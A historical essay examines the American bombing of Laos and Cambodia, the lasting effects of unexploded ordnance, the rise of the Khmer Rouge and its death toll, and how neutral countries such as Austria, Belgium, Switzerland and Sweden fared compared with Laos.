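Nearly four-fifths of the missions that Yamada and Yamada counted in Laos were in the south, where the bombing was mainly meant to stop supplies on their way to South Vietnam. It did not stop them. By the Vietnamese army's figures, deliveries were slightly higher in the dry season of 1971–72, after three years of Commando Hunt, than in the dry season of 1967–68. By then the route had become a network of about 20,000 kilometres.

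The bombing reduced the amount of supplies the North Vietnamese could move. After the air attacks ended, they delivered about three times as much per year as in 1971–72, though some of the increase came from better roads and preparations for the 1975 offensive.

The bombing also made the Trail dangerous to work on. At its peak, about 120,000 people worked there. Yamada and Yamada cite losses of about 20,000 dead, 30,000 seriously injured and 6,000 missing over the whole war, which they attribute mainly to the air attacks and partly to malaria and dysentery. Hanoi accepted the losses, and the forces in the South received enough to keep fighting.

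The Air Force attacked the Trail for years, and it had more aircraft for the task after Johnson stopped bombing North Vietnam. But as the CIA had found in 1966, the route could carry far more than the communists needed, so the Air Force could destroy a great deal of traffic without creating a shortage. *A War Too Long* (Schlight, 1996), an official Air Force history, calls the use of air power in the war as a whole sporadic and "relatively ineffective" and blames political decisions, an explanation that does not fit the Trail well.

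American leaders also meant the first bombing campaign in northern Laos, which began in December 1964, as a signal of strength to Hanoi. Yamada and Yamada report that Hanoi did not react, publicly or otherwise, to the first half-dozen missions.

### Bombs that did not explode

Many of the weapons were cluster bombs, which open in the air and scatter hundreds of bomblets about the size of a baseball. A bomblet that fails to explode can lie just below the surface for decades and go off when a child picks it up or a farmer hits it with a tool.

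| | Laos | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| Bomblets dropped | more than 270 million | about 26 million |
| Bomblets that did not explode | about a third, or roughly 90 million | 1.9 to 5.8 million |
| Contaminated land | more than 87,000 km² | about 340 km² |

The Lao figures come from Riaño and Valencia Caicedo, and the Cambodian ones from a 2017 report in The Christian Science Monitor. The areas are not directly comparable. The Lao figure, more than a third of the country, probably includes all land where unexploded bombs might lie, while the Cambodian figure covers only land with bomblets.

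*Decades After America's 'Secret War'* reports that unexploded ordnance killed or injured more than 300 people in Laos in 2008 but fewer than 50 in the year before the article appeared, after clearance teams had stepped up their work. Casualties fell even though the teams had cleared less than 2 percent of the contaminated land. They may have cleared the most dangerous places first, and people may also have learned to avoid the rest.

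Clearance has received far less money than the bombing did. Riaño and Valencia Caicedo put spending on the bombing at $13.3 million a day and on clearance in Laos at about $4.9 million a year, though the clearance figure probably predates the recent increase in work. At those rates, a year of clearance cost as much as about nine hours of bombing.

Lenhart and colleagues report more than 64,700 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in Cambodia since 1979, including over 19,700 deaths. American bombs caused only some of these casualties. The Khmer Rouge and the Cambodian, Vietnamese and Thai armies laid minefields, mostly in the west, and later fighting left more explosives behind. The unexploded American bombs are mainly in the east and north-east.

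### Are the bombed parts of Laos still poorer?

Economists cannot measure the bombing's effect simply by comparing bombed and unbombed places, because many targets were in remote mountains that would probably have been poor anyway. Both teams that studied Laos therefore used an instrument, the statistical term for something that influenced where the bombs fell but should not otherwise affect how rich a place is today. Their instrument was distance from places that the Americans had strong reasons to bomb. Both also used the brightness of night lights in satellite images as a substitute for local income statistics.

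Riaño and Valencia Caicedo divided Laos into 2,216 squares, ten kilometres across. They used distance from hidden parts of the Ho Chi Minh Trail and distance from American air bases outside Laos as instrumental variables for bombing. In the final version of their study (2024), they report that income per head was 7.1 percent lower for each standard deviation of additional bombing, a measure of how much bombing typically varied between places.

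An earlier version of their study compared age groups in heavily and lightly bombed provinces, using census records of about 561,000 people. The worst-affected groups had lost 0.2 years of schooling, out of an average of only four. They were also less likely to work in services or to have left their home province. Bombed villages had less access to electricity and clean water.

Yamada and Yamada separately studied 4,191 villages in the south and 5,678 in the north. In the north they also found lasting harm that grew over time. On their scale, the estimated effect of bombing on night-time light went from −0.10 in 1992 to −0.42 in 2013. In the south they found no reliable effect in 1992 or 2005, and a weak positive one in 2013. They suggest that the Trail's roads later helped trade, and that a new highway to Vietnam may have brought investment.

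The two studies disagree most about the land around the Trail, and the disagreement points to a weakness in both: distance from the Trail may affect today's income through more than the bombing. If the Trail's roads made nearby villages richer, both studies would underestimate the harm from the bombs. They would overestimate it if villages near the Trail were already poorer for reasons the economists could not measure. Yamada and Yamada control for population in 1950, which reduces the risk of overestimating the harm but does not remove it.

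Their northern result also depends on the method. In a working paper with the same title, Yamada and Yamada (2019) measured distance from the centre of Xieng Khouang province and found no robust effect anywhere in Laos. In 2021 they measured it from the most heavily bombed village. The later choice is more sensible, but a finding that appears only after such a change deserves some caution. Riaño and Valencia Caicedo also found harm in a study of the whole country, which supports the northern result.

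Both teams compare their results with an earlier study of Vietnam by Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland, who found almost no lasting economic damage from the bombing there. Riaño and Valencia Caicedo think the results differ mainly because Vietnam spent heavily on rebuilding and clearing bombs, while Laos spent very little.

Riaño and Valencia Caicedo consider unexploded ordnance the main reason the bombed areas stayed poor. In the earlier version of their paper, however, the effect of bombing shrank but did not disappear when they accounted for accidents with such ordnance. Lost schooling and poor public services probably matter too.

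### Why fertile land in Cambodia suffered more

In Cambodia the lasting damage depended partly on the soil. Bombs and bomblets need a hard impact to set off the fuse, and soft ground absorbs much of the force. Soft soil is often the best farmland, so the most unexploded bombs remained in the most fertile fields.

In *How War Changes Land*, Lin (2020) argues that farmers respond to this danger by avoiding work that is risky now and brings benefits only later. They use hand tools instead of ploughs, move slowly and leave new land uncleared. To test the economic effect, Lin compared American bombing records with the 2012 harvests of 3,617 household plots, matching plots that had been similar before the war. Households on very fertile land grew and sold less rice where the bombing had been heavier, but on poorer land it made almost no difference.

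Lenhart and colleagues tested the same idea by comparing communities just inside and just outside the edges of bombed areas, using a soil map from 1962, before the bombing began. On soft soil, farms in the bombed communities produced less than their neighbours' farms, and women's health was lower by about 7 percent of a standard deviation. On hard soil, where most of the bombs had exploded, the bombed communities had higher incomes and slightly better health.

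The economists explain the hard-soil result by arguing that people who lost everything rebuilt with newer roads, schools and equipment. That is possible, but surveys made decades later cannot include people who were killed by the bombs or never came back, so the result does not mean that the bombing benefited these communities. The economists' use of the inflated tonnage matters less, because the extra zero does not change which land counts as bombed. It could still distort their checks on how heavily each place was bombed. The study is still a preprint.

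Lenhart and colleagues also estimate that unexploded bombs have the same effect on farming as a 47 percent tax on productivity, which leaves output 27 percent lower. These estimates depend on their model of how communities save and invest, so they are less certain than the direct comparisons.

Clearing the bombs also puts small farmers at risk of losing their land. In *When the Bombs Stopped* (2024), Lin argues that unexploded ordnance keeps them poor but also discourages others from taking their land. Farmers are more exposed to land grabs where the bombs have been cleared or never fell. Those on cleared land may therefore need legal protection for their fields.

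## Civil war and the rise of the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge were a few thousand guerrillas when the National Assembly removed Sihanouk in March 1970. Five years later, their army of tens of thousands captured Phnom Penh. Their leader was Saloth Sar, who later called himself Pol Pot. Few Cambodians knew his name during the war, and villagers in his territory knew the party only as Angkar, "the organisation".

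The Khmer Rouge took up arms against Sihanouk in January 1968. The year before, his army had killed hundreds of peasants while crushing a revolt in the western province of Battambang, which drove many people to join the guerrillas. But their rebellion never came close to overthrowing him.

### From guerrilla bands to an army

American intelligence officers tried to count the Khmer Rouge throughout the war. Most of the wartime figures below come from the CIA's *Hanoi's Proxy War in Cambodia* (1973), a memorandum dated 9 May, and the CIA's *The Force Levels, Capabilities, and Intentions of Communist Forces in Cambodia, 1971-72*. Time's *The Rebels* gives a similar starting figure.

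| Date | Khmer Rouge strength | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 1970 | several thousand at most | CIA |
| March 1970 | perhaps 3,000 | Time |
| Mid-1970 | 20,000 | Vietnamese army history |
| 1971 | 5,000–10,000 combat troops | CIA |
| 1972 | 35,000–40,000 | later histories |
| May 1973 | 40,000–50,000 regular troops | CIA |
| 1975 | 40,000–60,000 | later histories |

The Vietnamese figure for 1970 is higher than the CIA's for 1971, perhaps because many of the new recruits were not yet fit for combat. Others served in Vietnamese units, which included "a significant number" of Cambodians, according to a separate CIA memorandum.

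Kiernan (1989), in *The American Bombardment of Kampuchea, 1969-1973*, gives much higher totals for Khmer Rouge forces, rising from 1,000 in 1969 to about 220,000 in 1973. The 1973 figure probably includes village militia and part-time guerrillas, whom the CIA left out of its count of regular troops. By either count, the Khmer Rouge grew enormously between 1970 and 1973. The other figures suggest that their regular army grew little after 1973.

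### What North Vietnam and China contributed

North Vietnamese troops attacked Lon Nol's army within two weeks of the coup, and by June they had driven it out of the north-eastern third of the country. Soviet archives indicate that Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, had asked for the offensive. Hanoi had its own reasons to attack, since Lon Nol had closed the port and ordered North Vietnamese soldiers to leave.

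As the North Vietnamese advanced, they organised the villages behind them. American soldiers captured a report on this work in the border area. The report, summarised in the CIA's *Assessment of NVA/VC Intentions in Cambodia*, covers twelve villages between 11 and 30 April 1970. The organisers spent the first two days preparing their own people politically, and the rest of the month forming Cambodian guerrilla units and a local administration. They had almost finished before the American invasion began.

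Hanoi could also send home Cambodians it had trained. About 3,000 had left secretly for North Vietnam after the 1954 ceasefire, and others followed. One man who later defected to Lon Nol's side told his interrogators that he had gone in 1964 with about 200 others. He spent six months learning Vietnamese, a year in political classes and two years in military training. His group of 800 started for home in October 1970, but because of sickness and death only about 500 arrived. In 1973 the CIA thought as many as 8,000 Cambodians had returned from the North.

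In 1971 Vietnamese combat soldiers in Cambodia still outnumbered Khmer Rouge soldiers by between two and five to one. Vietnamese officers commanded at first, but Hanoi-trained Cambodians gradually took over. When Hanoi moved most of its infantry to South Vietnam for the spring 1972 offensive, the Khmer Rouge could do most of the fighting themselves.

The CIA concluded that without Hanoi the Khmer Rouge "would not exist as a viable military and political force". The military part of this judgement is well supported, but the agency understood the movement's politics much less well. It named three left-wing intellectuals, Khieu Samphan, Hou Yuon and Hu Nim, as the party's leaders inside Cambodia, when Pol Pot was in charge. It also believed that the party obeyed Hanoi on major questions and that men trained in North Vietnam dominated its leadership. In fact, Hanoi did not control the army it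 had built, and Pol Pot had most of those men killed.

China's part is harder to measure. The CIA wrote that Hanoi was the only direct source of Khmer Rouge military supplies apart from captured weapons, but many of the weapons Hanoi supplied were Chinese. Sihanouk said in April 1973 that his side had received enough through Hanoi and Beijing "to keep fighting until 1975". China also gave him a home and a government in exile, which may have mattered as much as the weapons in the first years.

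Later histories report that Hanoi cut off supplies to the Khmer Rouge after the January 1973 peace agreement, to push them into a ceasefire. The CIA saw no drop in traffic on the supply routes that May. But by August the Khmer Rouge were short of ammunition, according to *The Proconsuls* (2025), an account posted online. The shortage is consistent with a cut in supplies, although that summer's heavy fighting would also have used up a lot of ammunition.

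### Sihanouk's appeal to the peasants

In a broadcast from Beijing on 23 March 1970, five days after his fall, Sihanouk called on Cambodians to resist the new government. He then formed an alliance with the Khmer Rouge, whom he had been fighting for two years. He became head of state in a government in exile, with Khieu Samphan as its defence minister.

Many peasants revered Sihanouk. Riots broke out in his favour in late March, and in Kompong Cham a crowd killed one of Lon Nol's brothers. Lon Nol's soldiers fired on people marching to the capital to demand Sihanouk's return. Vietnamese organisers also used his popularity, setting up a committee in his name when they entered a village and recruiting guerrillas through it. Peasants who joined in 1970 could believe they were fighting for their king against the men who had deposed him, and many did not know that a communist party was running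 the war.

Sihanouk's name clearly helped the Khmer Rouge recruit, since they had attracted only a few thousand fighters in two years of fighting against him. But he made his appeal within days of the North Vietnamese offensive, so no one can say how many recruits either would have brought alone. The pro-Sihanouk riots were mostly near areas that Vietnamese troops already controlled, and no national uprising followed. Sihanouk probably made recruiting easier in places where the communists could already operate.

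The Khmer Rouge needed Sihanouk less as they grew. In June 1973 he told the Italian journalist Oriana Fallaci that they would spit him out like a cherry stone. By the end of that year they had removed his supporters from the exile government and killed many of those inside Cambodia.

### Lon Nol's failures

Lon Nol began with an army of about 38,000 men that had mainly handled internal security. *The Outlook For Cambodia* (1970), an American intelligence estimate from August of that year, describes it as poorly trained, low in morale and short of qualified officers. The army had by then grown to about 135,000, so its few qualified officers had more than three times as many men to lead.

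In August 1971 Lon Nol tried to reopen the road to Kompong Thom, a provincial capital north of Phnom Penh that the communists had cut off for more than a year. His troops reached the city, but they were strung out along a single road. In November and December the North Vietnamese and Khmer Rouge attacked them. The army lost about ten battalions and their equipment, plus the equipment of another ten, and never regained the initiative.

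Lon Nol also made political mistakes. He abolished the monarchy in October 1970, which gave loyal peasants another reason to follow Sihanouk, and won a blatantly rigged presidential election in 1972. Officers stole their men's rations and sold ammunition, sometimes to the enemy. The CIA criticised his government for never making a sustained effort to stop communist organisers in the countryside, but it blamed the army's low morale largely on the defeats of 1970 and 1971, when badly trained recruits had to fight the North Vietnamese army. A better government might have lasted longer, but it would also have had to fight the North Vietnamese.

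In the spring of 1970 the government turned on the half million ethnic Vietnamese in Cambodia, whom it suspected of supporting Sihanouk and the communists. According to Heuveline's *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*, the army killed thousands of civilians, and about 300,000 people fled or were expelled to Vietnam in eight months. In mid-April some 800 bodies floated down the Mekong into South Vietnam. Lon Nol told the government in Saigon that it was difficult to know which Vietnamese were Viet Cong.

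These massacres probably brought the Khmer Rouge few recruits, because the movement recruited mainly among Cambodian peasants, many of whom also disliked the Vietnamese. But South Vietnam was Lon Nol's ally, and its troops treated Cambodians brutally when they entered the country. Kiernan cites a CIA report on a South Vietnamese captain who called in air strikes to drive people from their villages, seized their animals and made them buy the animals back. The massacres may have contributed to this brutality, though soldiers also looted for profit.

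### Did the bombing create recruits?

In his 1979 book *Sideshow*, the journalist William Shawcross popularized the argument that American bombing brought the Khmer Rouge to power. Kiernan then looked for evidence in the villages and interviewed dozens of survivors. In his *Roots of Genocide*, people describe joining the Khmer Rouge after raids on their homes. At Chalong, more than twenty villagers died and seventy joined the fight against Lon Nol. At Anlong Trea, bombs and napalm killed three people, and more than sixty villagers joined.

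Chhit Do, a former Khmer Rouge official, told an Australian journalist how the party used bombing attacks. After each one, officials took people to see the craters. He said villagers who had been through the bombing were terrified and "half-crazy", and ready to believe what the officials told them. Some fathers who had lost children supported the Khmer Rouge completely.

A CIA field report on Kandal, the province around Phnom Penh, also found that the Khmer Rouge were making B-52 damage "the main theme of their propaganda". Kiernan dates the report to the 1973 bombing. The Khmer Rouge told villagers that Lon Nol had asked for the strikes and that only his defeat would stop them. Residents said this worked with refugees and in bombed areas, and the report confirms that a number of young men had joined the Khmer Rouge.

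The report is particularly good evidence because it came from the government that was doing the bombing. It shows that the propaganda existed and had some success in one province, but not how many people joined or how many would have joined anyway. The Khmer Rouge also used force. The CIA found that elsewhere in Cambodia they had executed uncooperative officials, burned houses and moved whole villages into their territory.

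Kiernan's interviews are vivid and numerous, but he had no comparable group of unbombed villages to show how many people joined the Khmer Rouge without being attacked. His witnesses also spoke after the Khmer Rouge had become notorious, when it was easier to say they had joined out of anger at the bombing than out of belief in the cause. Still, reports from the time support their accounts. In September 1970 Lon Nol's own intelligence service blamed bombing for large civilian losses and warned that the communists were winning over the population. American intelligence had just found that many of the 66 "training camps" Lon Nol wanted bombed were political meetings in village halls and pagodas.

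Lon Nol's air force carried out some of the bombing. In his longer 1989 account, Kiernan attributes the attack on Chalong, and apparently the one on Anlong Trea, to Lon Nol's T-28s, which were small propeller planes. The villagers at Chalong blamed the Americans, with some reason, since Washington armed Lon Nol. But ending the B-52 raids alone would not have prevented either attack.

The bombing could also turn people against the communists or drive them into government territory. In one village in Kompong Cham province, bombs destroyed three-quarters of the houses in 1972, and the survivors expelled the North Vietnamese troops who had been staying there. In a 1971 survey of refugees in Lon Nol's towns, 60 percent gave bombing as the main reason they had left home. Many of them had moved into government territory even though they hated the bombing and the government had requested it.

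Economists have better data for South Vietnam. The authorities there gave each hamlet a score, and planes were significantly more likely to bomb hamlets just below a cutoff than those just above it, although the two groups had been similar beforehand. Bombing led more people to take part in the Viet Cong's military and political activities. This makes Kiernan's explanation more believable, but the finding cannot show how much of the Khmer Rouge's growth came from bombing, because the Cambodian insurgents also had a foreign army conquering territory for them.

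The boldest claim comes from Owen and Kiernan, who wrote in The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, that civilian casualties from the bombing drove "an enraged populace" into an insurgency that had previously had little support. They traced the 1970 coup, the rise of the Khmer Rouge and ultimately the genocide to the bombing. The dates only partly support this. The insurgency first grew rapidly in the spring of 1970, in areas the North Vietnamese had just taken. Almost half the bombs fell between February and August 1973, and by 9 May 1973 the Khmer Rouge already had 40,000 to 50,000 regulars. Most of their army therefore existed before the heaviest bombing ended, although all of it formed during a bombing campaign.

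### Did the 1973 raids delay the Khmer Rouge or strengthen Pol Pot?

Henry Kissinger blamed Hanoi, writing in memoirs quoted by Kiernan that it had organised the Khmer Rouge "long before any American bombs fell on Cambodian soil". He also remarked sarcastically that the United States had destabilised Cambodia "the way Britain destabilized Poland in 1939".

Kissinger was right about the training programme, which dated from the 1950s. But Hanoi did little for the Cambodian communists' revolt while Sihanouk was in power, apart from arming some highland tribesmen in the north-east from 1968. It began building a large Khmer Rouge army only in April 1970, more than a year after the first B-52 raid. His reply also leaves out the effect of Washington's actions after the war began.

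His defenders have a stronger argument about 1973, when the Khmer Rouge were advancing on Phnom Penh and American bombers stopped them. The US Seventh Air Force claimed to have killed 16,000 of the 25,500 fighters around the city, though it could not check the number on the ground. The raids did not stop every attack, but the city did not fall that summer. The Phnom Penh Post's *Leaks show failures, false hope* describes a State Department cable of 2 April that quoted a press report that the Khmer Rouge had "redoubled" their offensive operations after 25 straight days of B-52 raids.

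Journalists came to Phnom Penh in August expecting it to fall when the bombing ended. But according to *The Proconsuls*, Lon Nol's troops fought harder for a time, helped by the enemy's lack of ammunition. The Khmer Rouge kept Route 1 closed and cut Route 5 in early September. Yet the CIA found that in the last three months of the year they attacked only 10 of the 35 convoys on the Mekong, the city's most important supply line. One explanation is that the bombing had badly weakened the Khmer Rouge. Another is that Lon Nol's army could have held the city with less bombing than there had been. Both may be partly true.

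Kiernan argues that the bombing, by delaying a Khmer Rouge victory, gave Pol Pot time to remove his rivals within the movement. In his view the Khmer Rouge were close to winning early in 1973, when Pol Pot's group did not yet control the whole movement. Sihanouk's supporters, moderates and communists friendly to Vietnam were still strong in the countryside. Tufts University's *Cambodia* similarly concludes that the raids delayed the fall of the capital but also strengthened the hardliners and made recruiting easier.

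The best evidence for this comes from the Southwest Zone, one of the Khmer Rouge's regions of the country. American planes bombed it intensively in July and August 1973. In 1973 and 1974 the party purged four of the six leaders of its regional committee. Mok, an ally of Pol Pot, had two of them murdered, and the other two died after 1975. Kiernan believes the bombing tipped a delicate balance in Mok's favour.

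The bombing may have helped Pol Pot defeat the moderates, but the purges in the zone had begun early in 1973, before the worst of the bombing there. In 1971, party documents from the zone had already called for "a tight grasp" on the whole movement, and Pol Pot wanted to eliminate his rivals in any case. The bombing probably gave him an angrier population and more time, but Kiernan's evidence cannot show that the moderates would have won without it. An earlier victory would not have guaranteed a milder government either, since Pol Pot could have purged the moderates after taking Phnom Penh, as he purged others.

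Local leaders made a great deal of difference. In Kompong Speu province, the boundary between two zones placed some villages under Mok and their neighbours under Sy, a relatively moderate official. *State Terror and Long-Run Development* finds that villages under Mok had lower levels of education and skills than those under Sy just after the regime fell, and are still poorer today. Ta, who studied the same boundary, also cites evidence of much greater brutality on Mok's side. These findings support Kiernan's view that the factional struggle had terrible consequences, but they do not show that the bombing decided the struggle.

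### Why Laos did not have a Pol Pot

Heavy bombing was not enough by itself to produce a government like Pol Pot's. Laos received about four times as many tons of bombs as Cambodia, though its population was much smaller, and communists won there too. The Pathet Lao sent officials and soldiers to camps where many died, but unlike the Khmer Rouge, they did not empty the cities or kill a fifth of the population.

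Differences between Laos and Cambodia weaken the comparison as an objection to Kiernan's argument. He argues that the bombing helped an extreme faction inside a divided movement, and the Pathet Lao had no equivalent faction ready to take over. North Vietnamese advisers had worked closely with the Lao communists since 1954 and stayed with them to the end, whereas the Khmer Rouge distrusted Hanoi and drove its people out. Much of the bombing in Laos also hit the thinly populated mountains around the Ho Chi Minh Trail over nine years, while the 1973 raids in Cambodia struck crowded farmland around Phnom Penh within a few months.

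The most convincing explanation of the Khmer Rouge victory begins with the North Vietnamese army, which gave them territory, weapons and time to train. Sihanouk made them acceptable to peasants who would otherwise have avoided them, and Lon Nol's government was too weak to win the countryside back. Bombing drove an unknown number of people to join the Khmer Rouge, but it also killed many of their soldiers. Their actions in power depended much more on the beliefs of Pol Pot and his group than on the bombing, which did not create those beliefs.

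### The fall of Phnom Penh and Khmer Rouge rule

The Khmer Rouge began their final offensive on 1 January 1975. Phnom Penh had grown from about 600,000 people to about two million as refugees arrived, and the Mekong carried most of its supplies. The Khmer Rouge mined the river and had effectively closed it by early February. American aircraft then flew in food and ammunition under rocket fire. Lon Nol left the country on 1 April, the American embassy staff left on the 12th, and Khmer Rouge soldiers entered the capital on the 17th.

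The Khmer Rouge ordered everyone out of Phnom Penh at once, including hospital patients. They called the people they expelled "new people" and those who already lived in the countryside "base people". Heuveline writes that the new people faced forced marches, long days of farm labour, too little food, malaria and executions. The old, the sick and small children died first. By 1976 civilians throughout the country were going hungry, because the regime fed its troops first and exported food to pay for weapons. Clinics had lost their trained staff and their medicines.

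The Khmer Rouge also killed people for who they were, including former officials and soldiers, the remaining Vietnamese, Muslim Chams and, increasingly, members of their own party. They could execute anyone for breaking a minor rule. According to *State Repression*, a measure of repression based on local productivity predicts both the regime's production targets and where people died, which suggests that its economic plans helped determine how harshly it treated people.

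### How many people died from 1975 to 1979

The Khmer Rouge kept no national record of deaths. Cambodia held a census in 1962 and not another until 1998, so demographers have to work out the toll from the people who are missing. Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, used this calculation:

*excess deaths = population in April 1975 − population in January 1979 + births − deaths expected in normal conditions + arrivals − departures*

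He estimated the April 1975 population by working forward from the 1962 census, and the January 1979 population by working backward from 1998. His middle estimate for 1975 is 8.1 million, and his range for 1979 centres on about 6.4 million, a fall of about 1.7 million. Excess deaths were somewhat higher, because births during those years partly offset them.

Each step requires assumptions about birth rates, death rates and migration in years with poor records. Heuveline gave 47 of these quantities a range of plausible values and ran the calculation 10,000 times with different combinations. His results were:

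| | Middle estimate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Excess deaths from all causes | 1.9 million | 1.2–2.8 million |
| Violent deaths | 1.09 million | 0.73–1.46 million |

The middle estimate equals 21 percent of the people at risk, including children born under the regime. Men's life expectancy at birth fell to about eight years. Heuveline estimated violent deaths from the age and sex of the missing, since deaths from hunger and disease are usually distributed differently by age and sex than executions. More than 80 percent of those who died violently were male. The estimate of violent deaths is less certain because it relies on a model of how people die in a severe crisis without violence.

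Earlier estimates of the death toll ranged from 741,000 to 3.3 million. The highest came from the government that replaced the Khmer Rouge. It collected reports of deaths across the country but did not remove duplicates, so a death reported by several relatives could be counted more than once. Heuveline estimates about a half-percent chance that the toll exceeded three million, and about the same chance that it was below one million. Writers often say "one to two million", but he finds that the narrower range of 1.5 to 2.25 million is more likely to contain the true number.

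These figures exclude deaths in the civil war before April 1975, which killed about 300,000 people or fewer by most demographic estimates. They also exclude deaths in the famine after the regime fell, which some researchers have put as high as 500,000. Kiernan considers that number much too high. Khmer Rouge policies had left people weak and without food stocks, so the regime was partly responsible for these later deaths.

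### The Vietnamese invasion

Hostility between the Khmer Rouge and Vietnam continued after the victory of 1975. Border fighting grew worse in 1977, and Vietnamese troops entered Cambodia that December and withdrew after a few weeks. They invaded again at the end of 1978 and on 7 January 1979 took Phnom Penh, which the Khmer Rouge had abandoned.

People left the work camps to look for their families, and much of the harvest rotted in the fields. Foreign aid arrived slowly because the roads, ports and administration were in ruins. The Khmer Rouge retreated to the mountains in the north and north-west. Desertion and other losses had greatly reduced their army by the end of 1979, but the CIA's *Strength and Prospects of Pol Pot's Democratic Kampuchea Forces* later estimated that it had recovered to 30,000 to 35,000 men. The Vietnamese army occupied Cambodia for ten years, fighting Khmer Rouge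 units that used sanctuaries in Thailand.

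## Neutral countries that were spared and those that were not

The superpowers negotiated the neutralization of only two countries during the Cold War, Austria and Laos, as Crawford notes in *Three Attempts at Cold War Neutralization* (2003). He counts both as successes and writes that both stayed outside the American and Soviet blocs until the Cold War ended. He is right about Austria, but foreign armies kept fighting in Laos for a decade after the agreement, and its communist government was a close ally of Vietnam from 1975.

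### Austria and Laos

American, British, French and Soviet troops occupied Austria in 1945 and stayed for ten years. In April 1955 Austria promised Moscow that it would be neutral. The State Treaty of May 1955, which ended the occupation, does not mention neutrality. Austria's parliament passed a neutrality law in October, after the foreign troops had left, and other governments then recognised the country's neutrality. None of them promised to defend Austria, so it had no better formal protection than Laos did in 1962.

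The Soviet Union had an army in eastern Austria but few supporters there. Before the election of November 1945, American officials expected the Austrian Communist Party to win 10 to 20 percent of the vote, and the party hoped for at least 25. It won 5.42 percent and four seats. In the autumn of 1950 it called strikes over food prices. As many as 120,000 workers joined, but the strikes soon collapsed. Historians disagree about whether Moscow was trying to take over the country. In any case, one elected government ran all of Austria in 1955, and no party had its own army or province.

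Crawford argues that the United States settled for neutrality in Laos, as the Soviet Union did in Austria, because it was the weaker outside power there. The comparison works for the superpowers but leaves out North Vietnam. The four occupying governments commanded all the foreign soldiers in Austria, and each was willing to leave if the others did. The largest foreign army in Laos was North Vietnam's, and Wehrle concludes that none of the great powers fully controlled its allies in the region.

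Both blocs gained from a neutral Austria. The West saw the Soviet army leave the east of the country, and the Soviet Union saw NATO lose its direct land route between West Germany and Italy. Menon and Snyder's *Buffer zones* quotes a State Department description of the treaty as "creating a buffer zone between the East and the West". Neither bloc had a war to supply through Austria.

Austria could also detect violations and protest against them. When American military aircraft flew over the west of the country without permission in July 1958, on their way to Lebanon, the government complained and the flights stopped. The Americans could easily take another route. Neither bloc ever badly needed to cross Austria in a European war, so it is unknown whether either would have respected the country's neutrality then.

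### Belgium in 1870 and 1914

The treaty guaranteeing Belgium's neutrality applied in two wars but was honored in only one. Belgium became independent in 1830 as a neutral buffer between France and Germany, according to USIP, an American peace institute. Britain, France, Prussia, Austria and Russia guaranteed its neutrality in the treaty in 1839.

When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed a new treaty with each, promising that if either invaded Belgium, Britain would join the other in defending it. Both countries stayed out of Belgium, which they didn't need to cross because they shared a border.

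After losing that war, France built a line of fortresses along its new border with Germany. By 1914 the German army planned to go around them through Belgium. On 2 August Germany demanded free passage and offered to pay for any damage. Belgium refused, as the Hague rules required, and German troops invaded on 4 August. Britain declared war the same day.

The German chancellor admitted to his own parliament that the 1914 invasion of Belgium broke international law, so nobody had to prove the violation. Britain also honored its guarantee of Belgian neutrality and fought for four years. The guarantee failed to deter the invasion because German generals expected to defeat France before the small British army could make much difference.

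Britain also did not want Germany to dominate the coast opposite England, and it might well have joined the war even without the treaty. Belgium still gained something from the guarantee, since its allies restored its independence in 1918, but only after four years of occupation. German soldiers killed more than 5,000 civilians in the first months alone.

### What Switzerland and Sweden gave up

In the spring of 1940 Germany invaded five neutral countries: Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Switzerland and Sweden escaped.

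Switzerland mobilised about 430,000 men, a tenth of its population. After France fell, its commander, General Henri Guisan, moved most of the army into the Alps, where it could hold out longest. The army also prepared to blow up the Gotthard and Simplon railway tunnels, which carried German coal to Italy. If Germany had invaded, it would probably have lost the tunnels it most wanted.

The Swiss also made themselves useful to Germany by selling it weapons and machinery and buying gold, much of it looted, from its central bank. They turned back more than 20,000 refugees at the border, many of them Jews. The Swiss army and these services both made an invasion less attractive to Germany, and it is hard to say which did more to prevent one. Despite Swiss neutrality, American bombers hit the border town of Schaffhausen by mistake in April 1944 and killed 40 people.

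Sweden's concessions went further. It sold Germany about ten million tons of iron ore a year. From July 1940 it let German soldiers on leave cross by train to and from occupied Norway, and they made some two million journeys in three years. In June 1941 it let a division of about 15,000 men cross to Finland for the attack on the Soviet Union. Allowing troops through broke the Hague rules as plainly as the traffic through Laos did. Sweden stopped the transit in August 1943, when its army was stronger and Germany was losing.

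Britain protested but did not bomb the Swedish railways. It had little to gain from making Sweden hostile, since Sweden might then have joined Germany or given Germany a reason to invade. Swedish factories also sold Britain ball bearings. Britain had been less restrained in early 1940, when it and France planned to send troops through northern Norway and Sweden, supposedly to help Finland against the Soviet Union, but also to seize the ore fields on the way. Finland made peace in March before the expedition could start.

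Sweden therefore survived the kind of neutrality violation that led the United States to bomb Laos for nine years. The Americans could easily reach the Trail from bases in Thailand, and the weapons that came down it were killing American soldiers. They also had less to fear from Laos than Britain did from Sweden, because the Lao army would have added little to the other side if the government had joined it.

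### What political scientists have proposed

Four Princeton professors, Cyril Black, Richard Falk, Klaus Knorr and Oran Young, studied neutralization for the U.S. Senate's foreign relations committee. Their report, *Neutralization in Southeast Asia* (1966), recommended seriously considering neutralization for one or more countries in the region. They saw the alternative as keeping a large American army in South Vietnam for twenty years or more. Falk later attacked the legal case for invading Cambodia.

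NZPA-Reuter's *Neutralisation Favoured* summarises several conditions on which they thought success depended:

- The best time to negotiate is when all sides are fairly strong but none expects to win soon.
- Neutralization works less well in a country with revolutions and civil strife, so they expected it to be less effective in Southeast Asia than in Europe.
- It may not stop covert or indirect aggression, and could even make such aggression more likely to succeed.
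- It protects a country from outside interference only as far as the treaty itself is effective.

Laos in 1962 met none of these conditions. The communists were ahead and expected to win gradually, the country had three armies, and North Vietnam hid its troops from inspectors who had few powers. Austria in 1955 easily met the first two conditions, since neither bloc could win the whole country without a war and there was no civil war. The professors were writing four years after the Lao agreement, so its failures may have shaped their list. They developed their ideas in their book *Neutralization and World Politics* (1968), which covers the preconditions of neutralization and how to maintain it.

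Fazal (2004) studied a larger number of countries in *State Death in the International System*. She defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. She used event history analysis to follow each state through time and test whether some characteristic raises its risk of dying.

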